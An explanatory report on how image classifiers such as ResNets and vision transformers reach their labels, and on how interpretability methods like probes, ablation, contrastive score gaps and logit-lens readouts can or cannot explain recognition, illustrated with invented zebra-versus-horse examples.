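# Explaining how an image classifier recognizes objects, as distinct from how it processes images

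## What an image classifier does between the pixels and the label

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra", "horse" or "fire truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which process the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. The best-known public collection of such examples is ImageNet, whose usual version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training pictures. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) list medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and surveillance among the fields that now use these models, and they attribute the demand for explanations to the models' opacity.

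An image classifier is hard to understand even though anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every number in it. A medium-sized network performs several billion multiplications on a single photograph, and none of them is labeled with its purpose. Interpretability research tries to turn this arithmetic into an explanation that a person can follow. Many of its findings are true of the network but don't explain how it identified the object. To see why, we can follow a photograph of a zebra standing in grass through the two designs that most studies examine.

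### The zebra in a convolutional network

A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of pixels to represent the whole image. A widely used example is the 50-layer ResNet that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its input is a square crop of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network receives the zebra image as about 150,000 numbers.

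The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels, which the network moves across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. If a filter has negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right, the sum is large wherever a dark area has a light one to its right. On a zebra's flank, this happens every few pixels. The sums from one filter form a map of the picture. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier layers, and the maps shrink from 112 by 112 cells to 56, 28, 14 and then 7, while their number grows to 2,048. ResNets also have shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output, so each block only has to compute a correction to its input.

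The filters tend to be ordered from simple to complex, though nobody designed them that way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts how Zeiler and Fergus visualized the filters of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Early layers detected edges, and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. An edge detector is as useful for recognizing horses and fire trucks as it is for zebras.

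After the last convolution, the network averages each of the 2,048 maps into a single number. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this averaging to replace the fully connected layers at the end of earlier networks. Averaging removes position, so the resulting vector records how strongly each pattern occurred in the picture but not where. One more layer turns the 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores, one per class, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

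### The zebra in a vision transformer

Transformers were first used on language, where they process sequences of word-like units. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the design to pictures with as few changes as they could. They cut each picture into square patches and treated each patch as a word. A picture H pixels high and W pixels wide yields N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so our 224-by-224-pixel picture of a zebra becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

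A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token, which has 768 numbers in the base-sized model. The network adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each token to mark where the patch belongs in the picture. It also puts an extra token, usually written [CLS] for "class", at the front of the sequence. This token starts with the same value for every picture, so it initially contains no information about the zebra.

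The 197 tokens then pass through twelve blocks, each with two parts. In self-attention, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights computed from the tokens' contents. Several attention heads do this in parallel. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token separately. Both parts add their result to the token rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the state after any layer as the starting state plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added so far. An investigator can therefore split the final state into contributions from separate components, which makes transformers convenient to study.

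A convolutional layer can only combine neighbouring cells, so the network combines distant parts of the animal only in later layers. Attention can combine a patch of mane with a patch of hoof in the first block, but a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their models were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets when trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, and that the gap closed or reversed with 14 million to 300 million training pictures.

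The network computes the label from the final state of the [CLS] token and does not use the final states of the patch tokens. Any information about the zebra in [CLS] reached it through attention.

Some vision transformers vary this original design by averaging the patch tokens instead of using a [CLS] token. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) says the standard readout for DINOv2, a family of models trained on unlabeled images, is [CLS] joined to the average of the patch tokens. Some of these models also have register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) describes them as a store for image-level statistics that keeps artifacts out of the patch tokens. Adding the registers to the readout did not improve results in the comparison reported in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*.

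Researchers now commonly train the large network once and attach the labels afterwards. *DINOv3* (2025) reports strong results on many visual tasks without any further training of the image encoder. *CanViT* (2026) stored the [CLS] vectors from the five smaller DINOv3 models and trained a single linear layer on them to predict ImageNet labels. With such a layer, DINOv2 reaches 86.6% accuracy on ImageNet, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). CLIP, which learned from pictures and text together, doesn't need this layer. The user types the candidate labels, and the model turns each one into a vector and picks the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. The same robustness paper reports 68.38% accuracy for one of the larger CLIP models used this way.

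### From the final vector to the winning label

The last step is nearly the same in all these systems. The network holds a final vector of K numbers, F(1) to F(K), which one can think of as features of the picture. For each class c it also holds K weights. The class score, or logit, is the sum of the products:

score(c) = w(c,1) × F(1) + w(c,2) × F(2) + … + w(c,K) × F(K)

Many networks add a constant to each class's score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set it to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy. They read the weight w(c,k) as the importance of feature k for class c. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, call all the weights for one class its "class prototype" because they encode the pattern that raises that class's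 score. In CLIP, the vector of the typed label replaces these weights, and Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, compute the score as the product of the picture's vector and the label's vector.

To see how the sum works, suppose a classifier has only two features and two classes, and the zebra photograph yields 2 for stripes and 1 for mane.

| Feature | Value | Zebra weight | Horse weight | Adds to zebra | Adds to horse |
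|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Mane | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | | | | 4 | 0 |

Zebra has the higher score, 4 to 0. Networks convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The label with the highest score always gets the highest probability. Here, the probability of zebra is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 55.6, or about 0.98.

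The mane raises the zebra score by 1 but the horse score by 2, so it counts against the label "zebra". A method that measures only contributions to the zebra score would still list it as evidence for "zebra". If we delete the mane from the calculation, the scores become 3 for zebra and −2 for horse, and zebra's lead grows. If we delete the stripes instead, the scores become 1 and 2, and the label changes to "horse". The stripes settled this label, but we can only find that out by comparing both scores.

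In a real network, the final vector contains hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers, and nothing guarantees that any one of them corresponds to something a person would call a stripe. The formula also leaves out most of the computation, because it takes as given the 2 for stripes, which all the earlier layers produced.

### Recognition, processing and task activity

It helps to have separate words for the different things that go on in the network while it classifies.

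*Recognition* is the part of the computation that makes one label score higher than the others for a given picture. In the example, it includes the stripe value and the unequal weights that connect it to the zebra and horse labels. *Processing* is computation that recognition depends on but that does not itself favour one label, such as the edge detection needed to compute the stripe value. *Task activity* is the broadest term and covers anything that happens in the network during classification, whether or not the label depends on it.

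Suppose the example had a third feature, grass, with a value of 3 and a weight of 0 for both classes. This feature would fall under task activity alone, because anyone reading the vector could tell that the animal is standing in grass, but removing the number would not change the label. If both weights were 1, the scores would rise to 7 and 3, but the probability of zebra would stay at 0.98 because grass would add the same amount to both scores. If the classifier could also choose "fire truck", with a weight of −2 for grass, the feature would favour zebra over fire truck. Whether a computation is part of recognition therefore depends on which labels the classifier is choosing between.

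"Recognition" and "processing" are working terms here, since researchers have no agreed pair of words for the distinction. Wan and colleagues, for example, use "visual recognition" for the entire path from picture to label. They split that path into a backbone f, which extracts features, and a classifier head g, which turns the features into a prediction, so that the label for a picture x is g(f(x)). The distinction between processing and recognition does not match this split neatly, because the head only adds up the features it receives, and a feature that separates zebras from horses must have formed in the backbone. Research on the backbone is at an early stage, according to their survey, and mostly concerns the top layers.

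Vilas and colleagues observed that the tokens of vision transformers come to match the class prototypes gradually over the blocks, which suggests that there may be no sharp line between processing an image and recognizing the objects in it.

### What an investigator can do

A trained network is easier to experiment on than a brain because it stays the same unless the investigator changes it. She can run the same picture of a zebra through it a thousand times, record all its activations (the numbers each layer produces for a particular picture), and change whatever she likes.

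Researchers usually read a network's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to test what information can be recovered from them. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses a typical method. It runs the pictures through the frozen network, saves the activations to disk, and then fits a logistic regression to them. A linear probe on the last layer has the same form as the linear layer that *CanViT* trained to get labels out of DINOv3, but that layer produces the system's label, whereas no part of the network uses a probe's output.

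She can alter the picture, for example by covering the zebra's head or repainting its flank, and watch the scores.

An investigator can also alter the activations inside the network. In ablation, she removes part of the network, or sets its activations to a neutral reference value, and observes how the output changes. In activation patching, she takes an activation from the network's run on one picture and puts it into the run on another. Żukowska and colleagues use pairs of pictures, one showing an object such as a zebra and the other a copy in which an inpainting program has replaced the object with plausible background. Investigators often use such experiments to identify a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components or connections that they claim carries out a particular behaviour.

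All of these operations can produce true statements about a network without explaining the label. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this happens in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. One is that information may be recoverable from a network that doesn't use it, as with the grass at zero weight. They point to a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

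They also warn that when an experiment does change the output, it shows that a component matters but not necessarily what it does, since the same effect may fit several accounts of its role. Suppose an investigator ablates the edge filters in the first layer and the network no longer labels the photograph "zebra". She has shown that the label depended on those filters. But the network would probably also fail on horses and fire trucks, and she still could not say why the intact network scored "zebra" higher than "horse".

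## What an explanation of recognition has to show

The investigator learned no more about the zebra photograph by ablating the edge filters than she would have learned about a photograph of a fire truck. To explain how the network recognized a zebra, she has to find out what favoured the label "zebra" over the others, and she needs a way to check that the network works as she claims. Researchers have worked on parts of this problem when writing captions for bird photographs, interpreting brain scans and asking what a scientific explanation is.

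### Why zebra and not horse

A description can be true of a photograph without explaining its label. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a picture of a western grebe, a water bird. The picture shows a large bird with a white neck and a black back, but that description also fits a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species, on the other hand, is true of grebes in general but may mention features that this picture doesn't show. Hendricks and colleagues argue that an explanation has to be true of the picture and also distinguish the class from others, as mentioning the grebe's red eye does.

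They trained a system to write such explanations, using 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species with five human-written sentences for each photograph. One network generated a sentence from the picture's features and the predicted species. A second network predicted the species from that sentence alone. Training rewarded the first network with p(C | sentence), the probability that the second network assigned to the correct species C, which favored details that set the species apart. The second network named the right species for only 22% of the human-written sentences not used in its training, possibly because many of them fit several species.

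A combination of details may distinguish a class even when no single detail does. Many birds are black and many have red eyes, but Hendricks and colleagues point out that an all-black bird with a bright red eye is a bronzed cowbird. Similarly, several features inside a network may together single out one class, even if many classes share each feature.

The system in "Generating Visual Explanations" (Hendricks et al., 2016) does not report how the classifier reached its label, as the paper acknowledges. The paper calls an account that cites a filter's activation an "introspection" explanation and one that cites a grebe's red eyes a "justification" explanation. Hendricks et al. chose to produce the second kind because non-experts may find it more useful. If the classifier had recognized the grebe by the water around it, the system would still have been rewarded in training for a sentence about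 the bird's red eyes.

Their demand that an explanation discriminate between classes is just as reasonable inside the network. There it becomes a criterion of *contrast*: the explanation has to say why the network chose "zebra" and not "horse". For the two-feature classifier from the previous section, we can write the quantity to explain as a gap between two scores:

gap = score(zebra) − score(horse)

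Each score is a sum over features, so the gap is one too, and feature k adds this much to it:

[w(zebra,k) − w(horse,k)] × F(k)

"Gap" is a working name, but the formula is only a subtraction of one score from the other. For the zebra photograph it gives:

| Feature | Value | Zebra weight minus horse weight | Adds to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5 | +5 |
| Mane | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
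| Total | | | 4 |

The softmax function turns this sum into a product. A gap of 4 makes zebra e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as horse. The stripes multiply the odds of zebra over horse by e⁵ (about 148), and the mane divides them by e (about 2.7).

As with the grass, the mane's effect depends on the rival label. If "fire truck" has a weight of −1 for mane, the mane adds [1 − (−1)] × 1 = 2 to the gap between zebra and fire truck, so it favours zebra in that comparison. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 such gaps for every picture, and the label is "zebra" only if all of them are positive. An investigator can't go through them all, but she can start with the runner-up, and she should name the rival she chose.

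### Information that is present but unused

The feature values in this example were already named. In a real network, the investigator has to find out what the activations stand for, often by training a probe. If a probe can tell zebras from horses using the activations of some layer, does this show where the network recognizes zebras?

Neuroscientists have faced the same question with brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if a classifier can decode information from patterns of brain activity, this is strong evidence that those patterns represent it. The case for the dictum rests on using linear classifiers. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, much as a downstream neuron can, so whatever the classifier can extract should also be available to the brain.

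Ritchie and colleagues reject this step. A linear classifier may resemble a neuron, but it is "informationally greedy", meaning that it uses any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. In their best example, most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one brain-scan study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. A bias in how V1 responds to different directions appears to explain the higher accuracy there.

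Failure to decode information is not reliable evidence of its absence either. Ritchie and colleagues describe a macaque study in which researchers could not decode face identity from brain scans of areas where single-neuron recordings showed it was strongly represented.

Part of this trouble comes from the scanner, which averages over many neurons. A probe on an artificial network avoids that part because it reads exact activations. But training still sets the probe's weights to whatever works best for the probe, and these need not resemble the weights that the network's next layer applies to the same activations.

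One remedy is to check whether the decoded information predicts behaviour. In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) scanned 15 people who looked at 92 pictures of objects while doing an unrelated task. At each location in the scan, they trained a linear classifier to separate animate from inanimate objects and measured how far each picture lay from the classifier's boundary. Another 50 people sorted the same pictures as fast as they could. If the brain uses a similar boundary to decide, people should respond faster to pictures far from it.

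| Distinction | Locations where decoding worked | Locations where distance predicted reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate objects, 0 for inanimate |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |

So the classifiers found much information that had no detectable link with how quickly people sorted the pictures. Grootswagers and colleagues caution that the brain may still use this information, because their method assumes a particular relation between distance and speed. They also note that a correlation would not prove that the brain uses the information, and they call for experiments that interfere with the brain areas in question. Ritchie and colleagues make a similar point about V1, whose activity can predict behaviour because later areas depend on it, even if those areas have to transform its signals first.

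Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, further distinguish whether an internal state carries information about something, whether that information is useful for the task, whether it is in a format the rest of the system can use, and whether the system actually uses it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting others. They cite a convolutional network trained only to categorize objects, whose middle layers contained an object's pose in linearly decodable form, although pose is a nuisance variable for that task.

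They also show that the mere presence of information means little. With a complicated enough decoder, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects, and the average person's brain contains such a decoder. In an image classifier, the pixels correspond to the retina, and the network is a decoder that gets "zebra" out of them. Its layers can't add information about the photograph, so they can only discard some of what the pixels hold and rearrange the rest. If recognition required only that some decoder could extract the object's identity, the network would have recognized the zebra before its first layer did anything.

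Restricting the probe to linear readouts avoids this absurdity, but it assumes that later layers also use linear readouts. The assumption is safe at the final vector, because the network computes its scores from that vector with a linear readout. Even so, that readout may give no weight to a feature the probe can decode, as it did with the grass.

### Removing a part

To show that the network uses something, the investigator has to change it. The simplest criterion that follows is *necessity*: the label, or its lead over a rival, suffers when she removes the part. For a part A and a photograph x, a working formula is:

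necessity(A, x) = gap(x) − gap(x without A)

Deleting the stripes, which changed the label to "horse", lowers the gap from 4 to −1, so their necessity is 5. Deleting the mane raises the gap from 4 to 5, so its necessity is −1. These numbers equal the contributions in the earlier table because the last step of the network only adds. In earlier layers, where parts interact, a part's necessity can differ from its contribution.

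"Without" also needs a definition. So far it has meant setting the feature to 0, but an investigator could instead use the stripe value of the average picture as the neutral value. If that value is 0.5, the gap falls by 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, which leaves 0.25, and the label is still "zebra". The choice of neutral value therefore changes whether the label counts as needing the stripes, even though the network and photograph are the same. Hu and colleagues treat every claim about a mechanism as conditional on how it was measured, and they note that the results of activation patching can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they choose.

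Removing a part can also exaggerate or understate its importance, as Hu and colleagues illustrate with examples from biology and language models. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing exaggerates the region's contribution because it also disrupts circuits further along. In language models, when researchers remove attention heads, later components partly compensate, which makes the heads look less important than they were. An investigator who sees no effect from removing a part should therefore remove it together with its likely substitutes.

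The converse criterion is *sufficiency*. The investigator leaves only part A working normally, sets everything else to neutral values, and checks whether the result survives. A strict reading asks for the same gap up to a tolerance t:

|gap(x with only A) − gap(x)| ≤ t

A looser definition of sufficiency requires only that the label stay the same. With the stripes alone, the classifier still outputs "zebra", but the gap rises from 4 to 5. The stripes therefore pass the loose test but fail the strict one for any tolerance below 1. Researchers apply sufficiency tests to pixels, to find the smallest set that preserves a label, and to circuits inside the network. The whole picture and the whole network pass trivially, so a claim of sufficiency is informative only if the part is small.

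Neither necessity nor sufficiency separates recognition from processing. The edge filters are necessary for the label, and a sufficient circuit that starts from pixels has to include them or something equivalent, because the stripe detector needs input. Contrasting zebra with horse on a single photograph does not exclude the edge filters either, because the classifier cannot detect stripes without detecting edges, and the gap between the zebra and horse scores collapses without them.

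What gives the edge filters away is that their loss does the same damage to other classes. *Class specificity* captures this. Let drop(A, c) be the accuracy on pictures of class c before the removal of A, minus the accuracy afterwards. A working formula is then:

specificity(A, c) = drop(A, c) − average drop for the other classes

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier sorts pictures into zebras, horses and fire trucks. In its training pictures, zebras usually stand on grassland, while horses and fire trucks do not. The investigator removes an edge filter that all later layers rely on, then a stripe detector, then a unit that responds to grassland.

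| Part removed | Can a probe decode "zebra" from it? | Zebra accuracy | Horse accuracy | Fire truck accuracy | Specificity to zebra, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 88% | 95% | |
| Edge filter | Barely | 5% | 4% | 6% | −1.5 |
| Stripe detector | Yes | 20% | 87% | 95% | 69.5 |
| Grassland unit | Yes | 90% | 88% | 95% | 0 |

A probe would group the stripe detector with the grassland unit, since the activity of either one indicates whether the picture probably shows a zebra. An ablation study that measured only zebra accuracy would group the stripe detector with the edge filter. Distinguishing all three requires removing each one and measuring accuracy on all three classes. The results show that the stripe detector is the best candidate for recognition and that the edge filter does processing. They also show that the grassland unit is task activity, unless another unit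 compensates for its removal.

A part's specificity also depends on the other classes in the classifier. If the classifier also had a tiger class, removing the stripe detector would impair tiger recognition too, and the detector's specificity to zebra would fall. The stripes would still explain why the label was "zebra" and not "horse". So high specificity is good evidence that a part belongs to recognition, but a part with lower specificity, like the red eye of the cowbird, may also belong to it.

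### What the part does

Nobody has tested whether the "stripe detector" detects stripes. The removals show that the classifier's response to zebras depends on this part, but the results would be the same if the part responded to any strong contrast between black and white, or to the outline of a short-legged horse. Research on frogs has left a similar question open. Baker and colleagues recount that neuroscientists identified neural activity that supports prey detection but still disagree about its content and format.

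Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To establish a part's role, they propose, researchers should state the operation they think it performs and use it to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. This report calls that requirement the criterion of a *stated role*. If the part detects stripes, it should respond to a zebra's flank with the head and legs out of view, but not to a black-and-white cow. If it detects black-and-white contrast, it should respond to both. If it detects the outline, it should respond to a zebra with its stripes painted over.

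After assigning roles to several parts, an explanation still has to show how they depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues call organization. They illustrate it with an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. Corresponding regions in the two halves of the brain both showed activity that predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the waiting period. Each side could therefore maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side at a time would have suggested that neither mattered much.

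For the classifier, the criterion of *coverage* requires an explanation to show how the parts link the photograph to the scores, or at least to state clearly which steps it leaves out. An explanation that begins with a stripe value of 2 omits how the network got that value from pixels, and one that ends with a stripe detector omits why stripes raise the score for "zebra".

A precise version of this idea comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They distinguish two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match as well. If s(i) stands for the activations that the explanation predicts at layer i, and x(i) for the model's actual activations there, then over the relevant data:

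s(i) ≈ x(i) at each layer i

Suppose someone explains our classifier with a short program that counts alternations of dark and light along each row of pixels and outputs "zebra" above some threshold. Its output might match the network's on every test picture. But if the network combines local stripe patches with a body shape, the program is behaviourally faithful and still a wrong account of how the network recognizes zebras.

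The layer-by-layer condition is not enough on its own, because a copy of the network would match every activation without helping anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi guard against this elsewhere in their account by treating good explanations as compressions that help someone understand. A useful explanation is then much shorter than the network and matches its activations less accurately. Their definition refers only to the extent to which activations match, so how much accuracy an explanation can lose remains a matter of judgement.

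Finally, an explanation should hold for more than the photograph it was developed from. Its *generality* is the share of new pictures, from a range fixed in advance, for which its predictions are correct. If an investigator predicts that removing the stripe detector will stop the network from labeling zebras as zebras, and this happens for 92 of 100 new zebra photographs, the generality of her claim is 0.92. The eight failures are worth examining because they might all show zebras from the front, where the network could be relying on the shape of the face. Researchers can also test whether the explanation helps other people predict what the network will do.

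A claim about a network's algorithm may generalize to other networks even when a claim about its components does not. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. By analogy, suppose a classifier separates zebras from horses by their stripes, which unit 412 detects. If it were retrained from a different random start, it might still use stripes but detect them with other units.

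### Can recognition be separated from the rest?

An edge filter and a stripe detector both help cause the label "zebra", but under the criteria only the stripe detector counts as explaining recognition. The same edge filter helps "horse" beat "zebra" on a photograph of a horse, so it doesn't explain why a photograph got one label rather than the other.

The filter's activity does, however, differ between the two photographs. The stripe value is 2 for the zebra because the animal's flank has dense alternating edges. The filter processes images of every class, but later layers turn the difference in its activity on this picture into a higher score for "zebra". An explanation with full coverage has to include that pattern of activity. An investigator who sorted whole components into processing and recognition would miss it.

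More seriously, a network may have no parts that correspond to stripes or manes at all. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers can take the assumption of separate modules too far, since one group of neurons may serve many functions and one function may involve many groups. Hu and colleagues report that researchers could still decode information about a task from the prefrontal cortex even after excluding the individually selective neurons, and that in artificial networks a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance. They also cite experiments in which interpretable single units did affect a model's behaviour, so they recommend treating the choice of unit, feature or circuit as a hypothesis to test.

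The zebra example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the classifier has no stripe unit and no mane unit. It has a unit P that holds stripes plus mane, which is 3 for our photograph, and a unit Q that holds stripes minus mane, which is 1. The same scores now follow from different weights, and the gap becomes:

gap = 0.75 × P + 1.75 × Q = 2.25 + 1.75 = 4

If the investigator sets P to 0, the gap is 1.75. If she sets Q to 0, it is 2.25. The label is "zebra" both times. Removing the stripes from both units at once leaves P at 1 and Q at −1. The gap is then 0.75 − 1.75 = −1, and the label changes to "horse", as it did before. If she had only set each unit to 0 in turn, she might have concluded that neither is needed.

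The stripes are still necessary. The network represents them as a direction in the space of activations that does not correspond to any single unit, and "part A" in the formulas can be such a direction as well as a unit or a layer. Finding the right direction is hard because there are thousands of units and no one has documented what they represent. This reply does not guarantee a clean boundary either. If a network shifts its scores slightly toward "zebra" at every layer, recognition is spread over all of them, and the formulas will give many small values with no obvious place to draw the boundary.

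People can also reasonably disagree about how much an explanation has to cover. Baker and colleagues do not rank research on the information a system contains below research on the information it uses, because the two serve different purposes. Someone who wants to build a new classifier on top of an existing network needs to know what information its activations contain, whether or not the network used that information to assign its old labels. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they want to explain before deciding which kind of object could explain it. For a label, that means naming the pictures, the rival class and the point where the explanation starts. An engineer who worries that the network will mistake a horse in a striped blanket for a zebra needs to know what the stripe detector responds to and how reliably, but not how the network gets from pixels to edges. If she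 wants to find out why the detector misses zebras in fog, she probably has to examine those earlier steps.

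## Reading class information out of the layers

The engineer whose classifier misses zebras in fog needs to know how far into the network the evidence for "zebra" gets. A natural first step is a readout, in which she computes class scores from one layer's activations and checks where "zebra" ranks. To compute the scores, she can train a probe or use the class weights that the network applies at the end.

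### Training a linear probe

A linear probe reads the vector h that one layer produces for a picture. It has a weight vector v(c) and a constant b(c) for each class c, and it scores the classes in the same way as the network's last step:

probe score(c) = v(c) · h + b(c)

The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the products. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts v and b to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct class, averaged over the labelled training pictures. A zebra picture contributes 0.11 if the probe gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. She then measures the probe's accuracy on pictures it wasn't trained on, and repeats the whole process for the other layers.

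A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained probes to predict an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, from five image encoders' activations on grayscale pictures. At the best layers, the probes reached accuracies of 40.2% to 43.8%. Always predicting "white", the most common of the ten colours, would have scored 13.98%, so the activations contain information about colours that the pictures don't show.

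The choice of test pictures also matters. For the colour test, Chen and colleagues put all pictures of each kind of object in either the training set or the test set, so the probe had to predict the colour of objects it was not trained on. If they had split the banana pictures between the two sets, the probe could have learned to associate banana-like activations with "yellow". For a second probe, which predicted the kind of object, they held out individual pictures instead, because a probe cannot predict a class that is absent from its training set.

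As with the brain scans, a probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information. It can also be inaccurate when the information is present, for example because it was trained on too few examples.

### Reading tokens with the network's own class weights

Vilas and colleagues avoided training a probe by borrowing a technique from research on language models, where it is known as the logit lens. A vision transformer multiplies the final state of its [CLS] token by a matrix E, which holds one row of weights per class. The patch tokens have the same number of dimensions as [CLS], so E can multiply them too, after any block. For a token with state x, the method goes as follows:

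1. Compute E · x, which gives one score per class.
2. Sort the classes from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Find the position of the correct class, counting from 0.
4. Compute the token's *identifiability*:

identifiability = 1 − position / number of classes

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and we read a patch on the zebra's flank halfway through the network. If 40 classes score higher than "zebra", then "zebra" has position 40 and the identifiability is 1 − 40/1,000 = 0.96. If "zebra" comes first, the identifiability is 1, and if it comes last, 0.001. Random scores would give about 0.5 on average.

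A score of 0.96 means that 40 classes rank ahead of "zebra" at that token, and "horse" could easily be one of them. "Zebra" ranks above all 999 other classes only when the score is exactly 1, so Vilas and colleagues also report the share of tokens that reach 1. They tested seven transformers, six of them on five pictures per class from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet in which annotators have marked the pixels that belong to the object. The seventh has class weights for a different collection, CIFAR100, so it can't be scored on ImageNet's classes.

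| Transformer | Distinguishing feature | Patch tokens that rank the correct class first in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 blocks, 32-pixel patches | 60.73% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 blocks, 16-pixel patches | 67.04% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks, 16-pixel patches | 72.58% |
| MIIL | Better labels in its first round of training | 78.52% |
| Refinement | Extra module that aligns tokens with the classes | 79.64% |
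| CIFAR100 | Fine-tuned on a set with only 100 classes | 90.35% |
| GAP | Averages the patch tokens instead of using [CLS] | 52.09% |

Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time with 1,000 classes and 1% of the time with the CIFAR100 model's 100 classes. The high rates are surprising because training applied the class weights only to [CLS], except in the GAP model. Average identifiability rose from block to block in all seven models.

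The patch tokens get this information from one another. When Vilas and colleagues set the attention between different patch tokens in ViT-B/32 to zero, the rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, close to guessing. The rate did not change when they stopped the patch tokens from attending to [CLS]. Attention between patches is therefore necessary for class information, but removing it presumably hurts every class, much as removing an edge filter would, so the first result can't explain why a token ranks "zebra" above "horse".

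The correct class can be identified in earlier blocks from tokens that show the object than from context tokens, which show its surroundings. The difference is modest by the last block of ViT-B/32, where the correct class ranks first for 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of context tokens. Class information might reach the context tokens from the object tokens through attention, or the class weights might themselves respond to typical backgrounds, such as grassland for zebras.

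Vilas and colleagues deleted the object tokens at the input. The rate for context tokens dropped by 17.56 points to 38.68%, still far above chance, even though these tokens had no object to copy from. So the class weights do respond to context, and the drop suggests that copying contributes as well. Object tokens also did worse alone, at 44.70%.

Vilas and colleagues also counted pictures in which at least one patch token ranked the correct class first in the last block. For ViT-B/32 these made up 95.58% of pictures, although the network classified only 81.71% correctly. At least 13.87% of all pictures therefore had such a token but were misclassified, which is about three quarters of the errors. This shows that the correct class can be readable inside the network even when the network picks another class. The comparison is a little generous, though, because ViT-B/32 divides a picture of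 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches, and the correct class has to rank first in only one of them.

### Which readings could have affected the label

Of the seven models, only the GAP model uses the final states of its patch tokens, and it has the lowest rate in the last block. The others do not use them, so the 60.73% describes states that cannot affect the label. In a misclassified picture, a last-block token that ranks "zebra" first may have acquired that information too late for the network to use it. Readings from earlier blocks, where identifiability is lower, are more likely to show information that the network could have used.

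The class weights are more informative on [CLS], because each block adds its output to the token's running total. If a(b) is what block b adds to [CLS], the gap between two scores splits into one term per block:

gap = constant + sum over all blocks of [w(zebra) − w(horse)] · a(b)

The constant comes from the starting value of [CLS], which is the same for every picture. Many transformers also rescale the final state before they apply the class weights, so the terms need the same rescaling. For example, the constant might be 0, while the first ten blocks together add 1, block 11 adds 4 and block 12 adds −1. The gap is then 4, and block 11 did most to put "zebra" ahead of "horse". You can't tell from the sum where block 11 got its information.

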